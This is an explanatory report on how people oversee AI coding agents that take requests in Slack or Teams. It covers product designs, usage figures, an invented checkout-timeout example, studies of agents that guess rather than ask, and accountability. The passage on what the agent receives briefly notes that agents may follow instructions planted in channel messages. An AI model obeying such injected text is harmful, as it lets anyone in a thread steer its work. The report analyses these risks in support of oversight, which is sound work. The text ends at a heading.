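# Human oversight of AI coding agents that receive work through workplace chat

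## What happens when someone asks a coding agent for a change in a chat thread?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a company's code, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. People can start one from a workplace chat program such as Slack or Microsoft Teams by mentioning it in a message, as they would a colleague. The agent reads the conversation, works alone for minutes or hours, and returns with a change for someone to look at. To oversee that work, people must be able to direct the agent, watch it, stop it, and check what it made before the result takes effect. Someone must also answer for the result afterwards, but the people in a channel may be able to do all of these things without any of them thinking the change is theirs.

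### How a code change reaches customers

Companies keep a product's code in a repository, a shared store that also records past changes. On most teams, nobody edits the main version directly. A programmer works on a branch, which is a separate line of edits, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the page each proposal gets, which shows a description, a discussion, the changed lines, automated test results, and anything still blocking the change. Colleagues review the proposal by reading the changed lines and commenting on them. A satisfied reviewer records an approval, a statement from their account that the edits may be added to the shared code. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds them. Finally, the company deploys the merged code by putting it on the machines that serve customers. Some companies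 deploy within minutes of a merge, while others wait for a scheduled release.

Teams can enforce parts of this routine with branch protection, a group of repository settings that block a merge until the pull request meets certain conditions. The most important conditions for oversight are a minimum number of approvals and a list of required checks, which are automated test runs that must pass first. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules do not apply to a repository's administrators unless someone turns that option on, and a skipped check counts as passed. A team can also set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets every condition. If the team does not require approvals, a person with write access (permission to change the repository) can merge a pull request that nobody has read.

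### How common the practice is

GitHub connected its Copilot coding agent to Microsoft Teams in September 2025 (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Microsoft Teams*, 2025) and to Slack in October (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack*). Anthropic released its own Slack product as a research preview on December 8 (*Claude Code and Slack*, 2025). Three days later, Justice's *The Rise of Software Engineering Agents in Slack* (2025) listed four coding agents that people could mention in Slack: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

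Anthropic has since replaced that first product with Claude Tag, which it launched on June 23, 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version creates 65% of its product team's code. This figure covers one team at the company selling the product, and the announcement doesn't explain how it was calculated.

Other companies, including Shopify, have built their own agents. Shopify's agent, River, takes requests only in public Slack channels, so its usage figures are the cleanest count of chat-assigned work. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, a post to staff in May, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke (2026), wrote that 5,938 employees had worked with River across 4,450 channels in 30 days. River had authored about one in eight of the pull requests merged in the previous week. Shopify later reported 59,918 sessions (each one run of an agent on one task) in 5,170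 channels over another 30 days, and 3,536 merged pull requests that River had coauthored. If each pull request came from its own session, roughly one session in seventeen ended in merged code. Many of the others were presumably questions, since employees also use River to query data and inspect live systems.

The two Shopify accounts are hard to reconcile. Lütke reported 1,870 pull requests opened in a single week and a merge rate that had risen from 36% to 77% in two months. At that pace, about 6,000 would be merged in 30 days, well above the 3,536 in the later count. Neither account includes an explanation, but the week in May may have been unusual, or the company may count "authored" and "coauthored" differently.

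Stripe's *Minions* reports that employees at the payments company most often start its in-house agents, called minions, from Slack. By the second part of *Minions*, the agents were producing over 1,300 merged pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in the first part. People had reviewed all of them and written none of the code. The higher figure was current in March 2026, when Vo (2026) interviewed a Stripe engineer for *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji*. That figure includes runs that began in tickets or documents, so the number that began in chat is lower by an unknown amount.

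The same problem affects the most striking figures, which come from the financial software company Ramp. Its agent, Inspect, accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the main repositories in January 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and for roughly 75% by May, according to Port's *Inside the Software Factory*. But employees can start Inspect from Slack, a web page or a browser extension, and the percentages combine all three. Spotify's engineers can mention their agent, Honk, in a Slack conversation and get back a pull request. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a 76% rise in pull request frequency from AI tools generally, but gives no separate figure for Honk in Slack.

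Across the industry, Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that detectable agent-made pull requests rose from under 1% of the total in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026, based on data from 65,000 organizations. Greptile sells code review software, and its count includes agents started by any route, not just chat. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that build the agents or sell products around them, and none of the companies compared chat requests with the same work assigned by ticket. Still, thousands of people at a few large companies now routinely ask for code in chat channels.

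### A request in a payments channel

In this invented example, a support worker posts in a company's payments channel that customers' checkouts are timing out. The shop's server sends a card charge to a payment provider but stops waiting before the response arrives. One engineer suggests a longer timeout. Another would prefer that the server retry fewer times after a failure, "but not before Thursday's release". Then a product manager, who helps decide what the team builds but does not maintain this code, writes "@agent can you fix this?"

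Real requests can be just as short. At Ramp, a reply of "@Inspect, fix this" is often enough to produce a pull request, according to Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp's merged PRs*. The sample thread in Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* also concerns a slow checkout, but the employee in it asks Claude to compare delays against that morning's deployment and find the cause. The product manager's message contains no such instruction, and it doesn't mention Thursday or either of the remedies.

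From there the request passes through the stages below. Products merge or skip some of them.

| Stage | What happens | What people can do |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Mention | Someone names the agent in a message | Direct, through the wording |
| Detection | Software judges whether the message asks for code | Direct, by correcting a wrong guess |
| Gathering | The agent reads messages around the request | Direct, by restating what matters |
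| Repository | The person or the software picks the codebase | Direct, by naming it |
| Sandbox | The agent edits and tests code on an isolated machine | Watch; in some products also direct or stop |
| Status posts | The agent updates its progress in the chat | Watch |
| Summary | The agent reports what it did | Check, against the record of the session |
| Pull request | The agent proposes the change | Check, by reading the changed lines |
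| Review | Colleagues read the change and automated tests run | Check; direct, by asking for revisions; stop, by withholding approval |
| Merge | A person or an automatic rule adds the change | Stop, by leaving it unmerged |
| Deployment | The company puts the code into service | Stop, where release is a separate decision |

### Starting the work

Whether the product manager's message starts any work depends on the product. Anyone in the channel can give Claude Tag a task, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. By default, that includes people who never linked an account, as Anthropic tells administrators who are moving from the older app. Spotify likewise advertises in *Let's Talk Agentic Development* that it "lets anyone prompt an agent with a Slack message". At Stripe, Vo reports, a single emoji reaction can start the work. GitHub is stricter. Only people with write access to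 every repository in the session can start code changes, according to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack*. A product manager without that access could not start the work, but an engineer with it in the same thread could.

The software may next have to decide whether the message is a coding task. *Claude Code in Slack* describes an earlier Anthropic product with a mode in which Claude sorted each mention into coding or ordinary chat, with a "Retry as Code" button for wrong guesses. The product manager's message could be read as a request to explain the timeouts or to write new code. In Claude Tag, any mention that asks for something starts a session, which can end in an explanation or new code.

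The agent then gathers context, which for GitHub's product means the entire thread, and it needs a repository to work in. Here the products differ more than one might expect:

- Anthropic's earlier product inferred the repository from the conversation, sometimes offered a menu when several could apply, and let the user change a wrong choice.
- Copilot uses the default repositories for the channel unless the request names others. If the channel has no default, the repository from the first session there becomes the default for everyone, so one person's choice can decide where a colleague's request lands months later.
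- Claude Tag copies a repository into the session when the message names one that an administrator has granted to the channel, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*.

Nobody in the payments thread has named a repository. If Anthropic's rule is read literally, the session would have no code to fix until someone did. Yet in Anthropic's sample thread about the slow checkout, Claude prepares a fix although neither employee names a repository. Perhaps stored instructions for the channel specify the repository, but the sample does not include that detail.

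### While the agent works

The agent works in a sandbox, a temporary computer cut off from the systems that customers depend on. Anthropic creates one for each Claude Tag thread and discards it when the thread becomes inactive. Stripe runs its agents on the same remote machines that its engineers use. These machines are ready within ten seconds and have no access to real customer data or live services.

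This isolation replaces a human check. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop can approve commands one at a time. Stripe skips those confirmations, reasoning that a mistake can damage only one disposable machine. In Claude Tag, an automatic permission checker reviews each action and can block it, and administrators approve routine actions in advance. Both arrangements limit the harm an agent can do while it works. They do little to ensure that the retry setting it is about to propose is a good one, and that setting will eventually be used outside the sandbox.

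People can follow the agent's work if they choose to. For a longer task, Claude Tag posts a checklist and edits it as it works, but Slack sends no notifications for edits, so the thread can look inactive while the agent is busy. When Claude delivers a result, it links to a full record of the session, including every command, that anyone in the channel can open. Copilot moves each task into a dedicated channel, a format that Slack (2026) introduced in August under the name Slack Code. Stripe's engineers follow a run on an internal web page. At Shopify, the median session lasts 19 minutes and involves 50 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a test), so the person who asked may be in a meeting by the time the agent finishes.

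If the second engineer sees the product manager's message a few minutes late and wants to repeat that nothing should change before Thursday, a plain reply in the Claude Tag thread is enough. Anyone in the channel can redirect a running session this way, and the agent incorporates the new instruction into its task. Deleting a message doesn't withdraw an instruction, because the agent has already received it, so people have to post a correction.

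The answer is less clear for Copilot. GitHub (2026) wrote in its announcement of the current version that anyone could join the task's channel, redirect the work or stop the session. However, GitHub's documentation limits steering to people with write access to every repository involved, while other participants can "provide input", which Copilot uses as context. The engineer presumably has that access. For the support worker, steering an agent seems little different from giving it input that it will take into account, and GitHub does not explain how Copilot distinguishes the two.

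Stripe designed its coding agents, called minions, to run without supervision. An engineer can write the request and inspect the finished branch, but can't interrupt or steer the agent in between. Stripe made this tradeoff openly because it regards its developers' attention as one of its scarcest resources.

### From finished code to customers

Products also differ in how much a person must do before a pull request exists. Anthropic's earlier app notified the person whose message started the work and offered a "Create PR" button, which someone had to click to create the pull request. Claude Tag usually opens a draft pull request itself, under its own account, and posts the link. At Stripe, a minion gets at most two rounds of the full automated tests, then the branch goes back to the engineer who started the run. If the code looks good, that engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague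 to review it.

Stripe's procedure therefore puts two engineers between the agent and the merge, and it assumes that the requester can judge code. A product manager may not be able to, although some can. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, notes that the team's product managers now "code a lot". But if the requester in the payments channel cannot tell whether a change to the retry logic is safe, the reviewer is the first person to examine it competently.

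Reviewers have more and more code to examine. According to Linear, Ramp's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Fung describes the same shift on the Claude Code team, where people now concentrate on changes that need particular expertise. Spotify has begun "auto-merging what's safe". It had long experience with automatic merging before Honk, and its system for routine maintenance has merged more than 2.5 million automated pull requests over several years, most of them with no person involved. GitHub by default requires one extra approval on pull requests that Copilot opens from a shared channel, but only if the repository already requires at least one.

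Suppose that on Wednesday the agent in the payments channel chooses fewer retries, and the tests pass. A reviewer who wasn't in the thread sees a small, tidy change with a sensible description and approves it. Someone merges it, and it goes out with Thursday's release, which is what the second engineer wanted to avoid. The automated tests could have caught a setting that broke the checkout, but they didn't take the date into account.

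If payments start failing on Friday, the company will look for the owner, the person who must answer for a change once it is in use. The support worker only reported a problem, and the engineers only offered opinions. The reviewer approved the code change as written. In Claude Tag, an administrator can look up who requested the task, and would find a product manager who asked whether somebody could fix the problem.

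## What gets lost when a conversation becomes a task?

The product manager's request in the payments channel, "@agent can you fix this?", is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that determine the right result. People often send one another underspecified requests, usually without harm, because the recipient can ask what they mean before doing much work. A coding agent may not ask, in which case it has to fill the gaps from whatever part of the conversation it received.

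### How people settle what they mean

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe this back-and-forth in *Grounding in Communication*. In their view, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when one person has said something and the other has given some evidence of understanding it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. The two extra turns repair a small mishearing. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and it ends when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. People who phone for a number usually repeat it back, for example, while gossip needs much less checking.

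People look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod or an "uh huh", because silence could also mean that the listener misunderstood. A fitting reply is better evidence, since it is hard to answer a question properly without understanding it. A coding agent gives little evidence of understanding early on, when a mistake would be easy to correct. A status post announcing that work has begun would look the same whether or not the agent had understood the request. Claude Tag's checklist is more useful, because a wrong item can reveal a misunderstanding, but only to someone who opens the thread. The first fitting reply is often the pull request, which arrives after the work is done.

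The same theory explains why the request was so short. People in conversation try to minimize their combined effort, and saying something rough and letting the listener ask questions often takes less effort than composing a perfect instruction. Between colleagues, "fix this" is an efficient message. It stops being efficient when the listener guesses instead of asking, because somebody later has to notice and undo a wrong change.

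How hard it is to repair a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Face to face, people can see a puzzled look and respond at once. With email, writers can revise a message before sending it and readers can reread it, but the two are not present at the same time. Clark and Brennan argue that this makes any repair started by the listener take a lot of effort, so writers should take more care beforehand. Workplace chat falls in between. While everyone is online, it works much like a conversation, so people write short messages and expect a quick reply. But a requester who tags an agent and goes into a meeting has in effect sent an email. This is an inference from a theory about pairs of people, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on agents.

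### What a chat log holds

A channel also has more than two people in it, and they rarely discuss one thing at a time. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (2021), a study of a chat service for programmers, describes the messages as unstructured, informal and interleaved, with one conversation running through another. Researchers have tried for years to write software that separates such conversations. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018) checked an earlier, widely used collection of conversations that software had extracted from chat logs. Only 20% of them were either entirely right or the correct beginning of a real conversation. Another 58% lacked messages, 3% contained messages from other conversations, and 19% had both faults. *Dialogue Disentanglement in Software Engineering* (2021) found that five popular methods also performed poorly on technical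 discussions among programmers.

Current language models probably do this far better, since all of those methods are at least five years old. Slack's threads also help by keeping replies under the message they answer, but people don't always reply in the thread. The second engineer could easily have posted the remark about Thursday as a new message in the channel, between unrelated messages about lunch and someone else's bug.

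There is still a good argument for assigning work from chat. As Alkadhi, Johanssen and colleagues (2017) point out in *REACT*, developers' chat is a rich source of the reasons behind their decisions, and developers resist recording those reasons anywhere else because it interrupts them and takes mental effort. A ticket that said only "Fix checkout timeouts" would leave out both of the engineers' remedies and any mention of Thursday. An agent that reads the thread has a chance of taking them into account. A messy thread should therefore be compared with the ticket a busy person would actually have written, which may be as short as the product manager's message and lack the discussion that came before it.

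### What the agent receives

That advantage depends on the right messages reaching the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code in Slack, the product that Claude Tag replaced, Claude receives all the messages in a thread when mentioned there, and recent channel messages when mentioned in the main channel. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Slack*, a help page for the wider Slack app, gives tighter limits of the last 20 messages in a channel, 50 in a thread, and 100 if someone forwards the thread to Claude directly.

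The two descriptions don't quite agree about threads. If the limit of 50 applied to coding sessions too, the agent would miss the opening messages of a long outage discussion, where the support worker described the problem. In a busy channel, 20 messages can go by in a few minutes. Claude also doesn't see later edits to a message, according to the same help page. If the second engineer edited the original remark to change "Thursday" to "Friday", everyone in the channel would see the new date, but the agent would still have the old one.

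The agent may treat the messages that do reach it as instructions. Anthropic warns that Claude "may follow directions from other messages in the context" and advises people to use it only in conversations they trust. This is a security risk, because anyone who can get text into the thread may be able to steer the agent. It can also cause problems when everyone in the thread means well. The agent could take the first engineer's suggestion of a longer timeout as an instruction when the engineer was only thinking aloud. A separate problem is whether that engineer had the authority to decide.

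Anthropic advises people to name files, functions or error messages in their requests and to explain what "done" looks like, including whether Claude should write tests or open a pull request. In effect, it is asking them to write a good ticket in Slack.

### What the payments request leaves open

At least five choices remain for the agent.

| Choice | What people wrote | Plausible readings |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
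| Which fix? | One engineer suggested a longer timeout, the other fewer retries | Either remedy, both, or first find out why the provider is slow |
| Which repository? | Nothing | The checkout service, a shared payments library, or a separate store of settings |
| Does Thursday's limit apply? | "but not before Thursday's release", about fewer retries | Hold back only the retry change, or hold back every change to the checkout |
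| Which tests? | Nothing | Run the existing ones, or add new ones for slow responses and double charges |
| Whether to merge? | Nothing | Leave a draft, or merge once the required checks pass |

Reducing retries and lengthening the timeout would affect customers differently. When the shop's server stops waiting for the payment provider, the provider may still charge the card. If the server then tries again, the customer could pay twice, unless the system can recognize a repeated charge. Fewer retries would reduce that risk but let more checkouts fail. A longer timeout would give the provider more time to respond but could keep the customer waiting longer. The existing tests might pass with either change, so a passing result wouldn't show which one the team wanted.

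Thursday is the hardest of the five, because the second engineer attached the date to only one remedy. A colleague would probably guess that the team wants no changes to the checkout just before a release. A more literal reader could choose the longer timeout, merge it on Wednesday, and break no written rule. Reading the whole thread does not settle this, because only the engineer knows what the date was meant to cover.

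### Which gaps do the most damage

Researchers have studied gaps like these by removing information from complete coding tasks and measuring how often agents still succeed. In an influential early study, *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, all of which human annotators had judged complete enough to solve, and had a language model write a vaguer summary of each. Agents then received either the full report, only the summary, or the summary plus the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

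Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model by this measure, recovered 89% of the performance it achieved with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. However, the researchers had to make the questions compulsory, because the models went ahead without asking any unless explicitly told to interact. The summaries used in the study were also vaguer than most real vague reports, which tend to keep error messages, snippets of code and fragments of conversation. A real thread may therefore give an agent more information.

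Those models are now old, and newer experiments distinguish between kinds of missing information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks for *AM-Bench*. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Z.ai in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it reads. They ran every combination of task version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and respected every constraint in the complete version.

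| Information in the request | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

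Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a requester would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but none of the finished runs was acceptable.

The zero is less damning than it looks because the researchers scored agents against rules that nobody had told them and deliberately left forbidden tools within reach. A human contractor in the same position would break some of those rules too. Still, the result shows that the agents' own caution was no substitute for a stated limit, and that the finished work showed little sign of the problem.

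So in the payments thread, it matters whether the remark about Thursday reaches the agent. If it does, the constraint is ambiguous, and agents in the experiment handled about a third of such cases correctly. If the remark is too far back in the thread for the agent to read, the constraint is missing. These percentages don't predict how agents would perform at a real company, because none of the 48 tasks began in a chat and nobody answered the agents' questions. But losing one message could move the request from the second-to-last row of the table to the last.

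Choosing a repository resembles the tasks in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how agents handle vague instructions for operating software, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. Each of the 69 tasks had 32 versions, which differed only in how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and how far a mistake would spread.

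Naming the target mattered most. When the instruction fully named the target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, meaning the agent did what the instruction intended and nothing more. When the reference was vague and fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 8.6% of these runs were safe successes, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action itself did less harm, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. The stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of all runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems.

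The "this" in "fix this" is a vague reference of the same kind. The comparison is limited, though, because the agents in that study acted on simulated systems with no confirmation step, whereas a pull request in the wrong repository is annoying but easy to close. The study also used fairly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Its most useful finding for a chat request is probably the ranking, which implies that a team with time to add only one detail should name the thing that needs changing.

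### Whether agents ask

An agent could avoid many of these errors by asking a question, if it notices that it needs to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when they need to, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in racing data without a definition of quick. In others, two instructions contradicted each other. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap.

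Four leading models of early 2026 solved between 67% and 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information up front, but between 1% and 9% when they had to decide what to ask. They did better on database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39%, down from 91% with full information. An agent could not solve a task until it had resolved every gap, so missing one question lowered its score as much as missing five.

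Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably. On the test's public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the leading model scored about 80 in December 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the current list but had a combined 24% in the original results. Even so, the top scores are about twice Opus 4.6's current score, so the spring figures are well out of date as a measure of the state of the art.

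Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 on the same list, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 40. The test's instructions also help the agents by telling them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve.

Commercial products may not come with such instructions. In May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported how several of them performed on tasks from the same test. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% with its default settings and 53% after the researchers added guidance on when and how to ask questions and another tool for asking them. The same kind of tuning raised Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Some products had a built-in way to ask questions but discouraged or blocked its use once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. A company that connects an agent to Slack is therefore partly choosing, perhaps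 without realizing it, how often the agent will ask questions.

Agents also tend to ask about the wrong things. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, they asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not consistently more often when the intended action was vaguer, and higher stakes had little effect. The researchers suggest that an agent can see several possible targets and ask which one the user meant, while a vague purpose gives it nothing as definite to ask about. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked about constraints. They estimated how success rates would have changed if every agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. In the payments thread, an agent would be most likely to ask "Which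 repository?" and might never ask about Thursday.

### A question that arrives halfway through

The timing of an agent's questions matters in a chat because the people who could answer them move on to other things. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes a test of three models on 100 underspecified office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

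Some of that delay is unavoidable. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of a database task, it identified 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to the data. An agent in the payments channel might also need to read the code to discover that the shop has two timeouts, one in the checkout and one in a shared library. By then the product manager could be in a meeting, and may not know the answer anyway. The question goes unanswered until somebody sees it, or the agent picks one of the timeouts and carries on.

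The best evidence from everyday use covers interactive sessions, with people at their keyboards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 such sessions with Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. However, Claude itself classified the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that it may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. The data also can't show how often it should have asked but didn't. None of these figures cover sessions that began in Slack, where a question may wait an hour for a reply.

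### How far inference can replace questions

Perhaps agents won't need to ask so much. A good colleague gets a lot right from a few words, and stronger models are getting better at this too. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the full descriptions behind them averaged 193 requirements. Each model questioned a simulated user, then wrote an account of what the user appeared to want. Each requirement scored 1 if the account captured it, 0 if the account left it out and −1 if the account contradicted it, and the final score was the average.

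GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best descriptions, with an average score of 0.73, but only a fifth of its questions uncovered a requirement, the lowest share of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most productive questions but scored 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have made better use of each answer and filled in much of the rest from general knowledge of what such software needs. The simulated user also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have helped it. These results are evidence that a capable model can reconstruct a great deal from a short request.

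But the same model did poorly on HiL-Bench, which removes the facts that general knowledge can't supply. The difference probably depends on what kind of information is missing. A capable model can infer that a payments change needs a test for double charges, because most competent engineers would want one, but it can't infer from general knowledge that this team is nervous about Thursday, or which of two engineers the others would defer to.

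How people behave also matters. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated users three personalities, based on records of real developers working with coding agents. The six models averaged 0.61 with users who gave precise answers and kept their goals stable, 0.43 with vague users, and 0.44 with users who changed their minds. A channel can produce both problems even if each person in it is clear. If one person asks for a longer timeout and another prefers fewer retries, an agent that treats the thread as a single voice would see one user giving unclear and shifting instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol coped with vague users partly by continuing to ask questions, typically for 14 or 15 rounds. A product manager probably wouldn't tolerate that in a Slack thread, in front of the whole payments team.

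### How small guesses add up

Even an agent that guesses well will often get something wrong when a request requires several guesses. If the agent has a 90% chance of making each of the five choices in the payments thread correctly, and the choices are independent, its chance of getting all five right is 59% (0.9⁵). With a better model that makes each choice correctly 98% of the time, that chance rises to 90%. A modest improvement in each choice would therefore cut the share of flawed results from about four in ten to one in ten.

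The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but in a real thread they are not. An agent that picks the wrong repository will probably also run the wrong tests. An agent that chooses fewer retries is clearly subject to the Thursday limit, while one that chooses a longer timeout may not be. If each choice is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all five right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 90%, if all five always did. At 98%, the range is 90% to 98%.

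In practice the errors would probably cluster, because misreading the conversation once can cause several wrong choices. More requests would then be entirely right than the 59% suggests, but the failures would be worse, since the agent could choose the wrong fix, put it in the wrong place and merge it at the wrong time. A good question would also be more valuable. If the agent asked the second engineer whether anything in the checkout should change before Thursday, the answer would settle the limit and whether to merge now, and quite possibly which fix to use.

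## Who is responsible for a change that a channel asked for?

Suppose the agent in the payments channel does ask whether anything in the checkout should change before Thursday. The product manager, who started the work, tells it to go ahead today, and a minute later the second engineer, who raised the date, tells it to wait. Claude Tag lets anyone in a channel redirect a session, so the agent now has contradictory instructions from two people with equal standing. They would probably sort it out between themselves, but the thread doesn't establish who must approve the change or who must answer for it if payments fail.

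### The jobs one developer used to do

Without an agent, one engineer would probably have picked up the timeout problem, chosen between the two fixes, written the code, opened the pull request under their own name, and taken the call if the checkout broke on Friday. Only the review would have needed someone else. Asking an agent in chat spreads these jobs across several people and adds an administrator, who decides what the agent can access.

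| Role | What the role involves | Who fills it in the payments thread |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Requester | Starts the agent's work | The product manager |
| Others who shaped the request | Describe the problem or suggest a fix | The support worker and both engineers |
| Author | The account that the pull request lists as its source | Depends on the product |
| Administrator | Grants the agent access to code and tools | Whoever set up the channel, perhaps months ago |
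| Reviewer | Approves the change | An engineer who wasn't in the thread |
| Owner | Answers for the change after release | Nobody |

Nobody on the team chose the fix, either, so if someone asks on Friday why the team preferred fewer retries to a longer timeout, no one can explain. The reviewer came closest to choosing it, but saw only the option the agent had picked.

Many companies would fill the last row by default from the repository's CODEOWNERS file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of the code. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to check this file to find out who owns something. If the file lists the payments team, that team owns the retry setting, whoever asked for the change. This answer is reasonable, but the owner is a group, and two of its members disagreed about the fix.

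### Two ways to give an agent an identity

Who the author of a change is and what part the administrator has in the work depend on whose account the agent uses. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* compares two arrangements the company has offered.

| | Claude Code in Slack | Claude Tag in a channel |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Acts as | The requester | Itself, through accounts that an administrator set up |
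| Access | The requester's own repositories and tools | Whatever an administrator granted to the channel |
| Recorded author | The requester | The Claude GitHub App |
| Billing | The requester's paid seat | The organization |

With Claude Code in Slack, the agent could reach only the repositories that the requester had personally connected, so a product manager without access to the payments code could not use the agent to change it. Each session also counted against the requester's own usage limits. Claude Tag instead draws on a shared budget, which administrators can cap for each channel, so one person's careless requests use up everyone's allowance.

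Claude Tag also has the same permissions no matter who asks. The support worker could ask how often the checkout retries a payment and get an answer from code they aren't allowed to open. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, where Noah Zweben, who works on Claude Code, calls the design unusual but necessary.

Zweben gives two reasons. Agents increasingly schedule their own tasks and respond to events, so they often work when no user is present. And when several people steer one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to use. Zweben's example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, which is similar to the payments thread. If the agent had used the product manager's account, it would have carried out the second engineer's instructions with the product manager's permissions.

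A shared channel session also has security benefits. It has no personal credentials by default, so nobody can use it to open a colleague's private documents. If something goes wrong, an administrator can revoke one identity instead of checking dozens of user accounts.

These are good arguments about access, but they leave the hard decision to the administrator, who must decide in advance for everyone in the channel and everyone who joins later. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that people join channels for visibility or convenience, yet membership now determines who can have Claude reach a repository. Adding someone to the payments channel to follow an outage also gives them an agent that may be able to change the payments code. That person may not even work for the company. Anthropic notes that once an administrator has turned Claude on in a channel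 shared with another business, it can use credentials attached directly to that channel for the other business's staff.

Anthropic gives administrators two suggestions that can conflict. Zweben writes that they can limit each channel's access to what suits its least-privileged member, but also that the teams who benefit most grant Claude generous access from the start. An administrator can't easily follow both in a channel that contains support workers and payments engineers. If the support workers shouldn't see the payments code, the cautious setting prevents the agent from helping the engineers with it.

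One control does depend on a person's own permissions. Anthropic lets companies appoint channel managers, who can add repositories to their channels without being full administrators. According to Anthropic's GitHub setup guide, they can add only repositories where their own GitHub accounts have admin access. This check applies when someone grants access, not when someone uses it.

### A check on the person asking

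Anthropic plans to add such a check for organizations with more complicated access rules. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. In early December, Anthropic still told customers that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, already has a similar check. It gives each agent a "composite identity", which combines the agent's account with that of the person who started the work. *Composite identity* (GitLab, 2025) explains that both need permission to open a resource, so a user can't have an agent read a project that is closed to the user or a confidential report that is closed to the agent. GitLab makes an exception for scheduled runs, because no human user is present.

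A check like this would stop a product manager without repository access from getting the agent to change the payments code. It would be harder to apply if the product manager started the session and an engineer redirected it halfway through, because the system would have to decide whose permissions counted. Anthropic moved away from personal permissions because of this difficulty. The system could require everyone who had given an instruction to have access, but then one helpful reply from the support worker might lock the agent out of the code.

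### Changes since the summer

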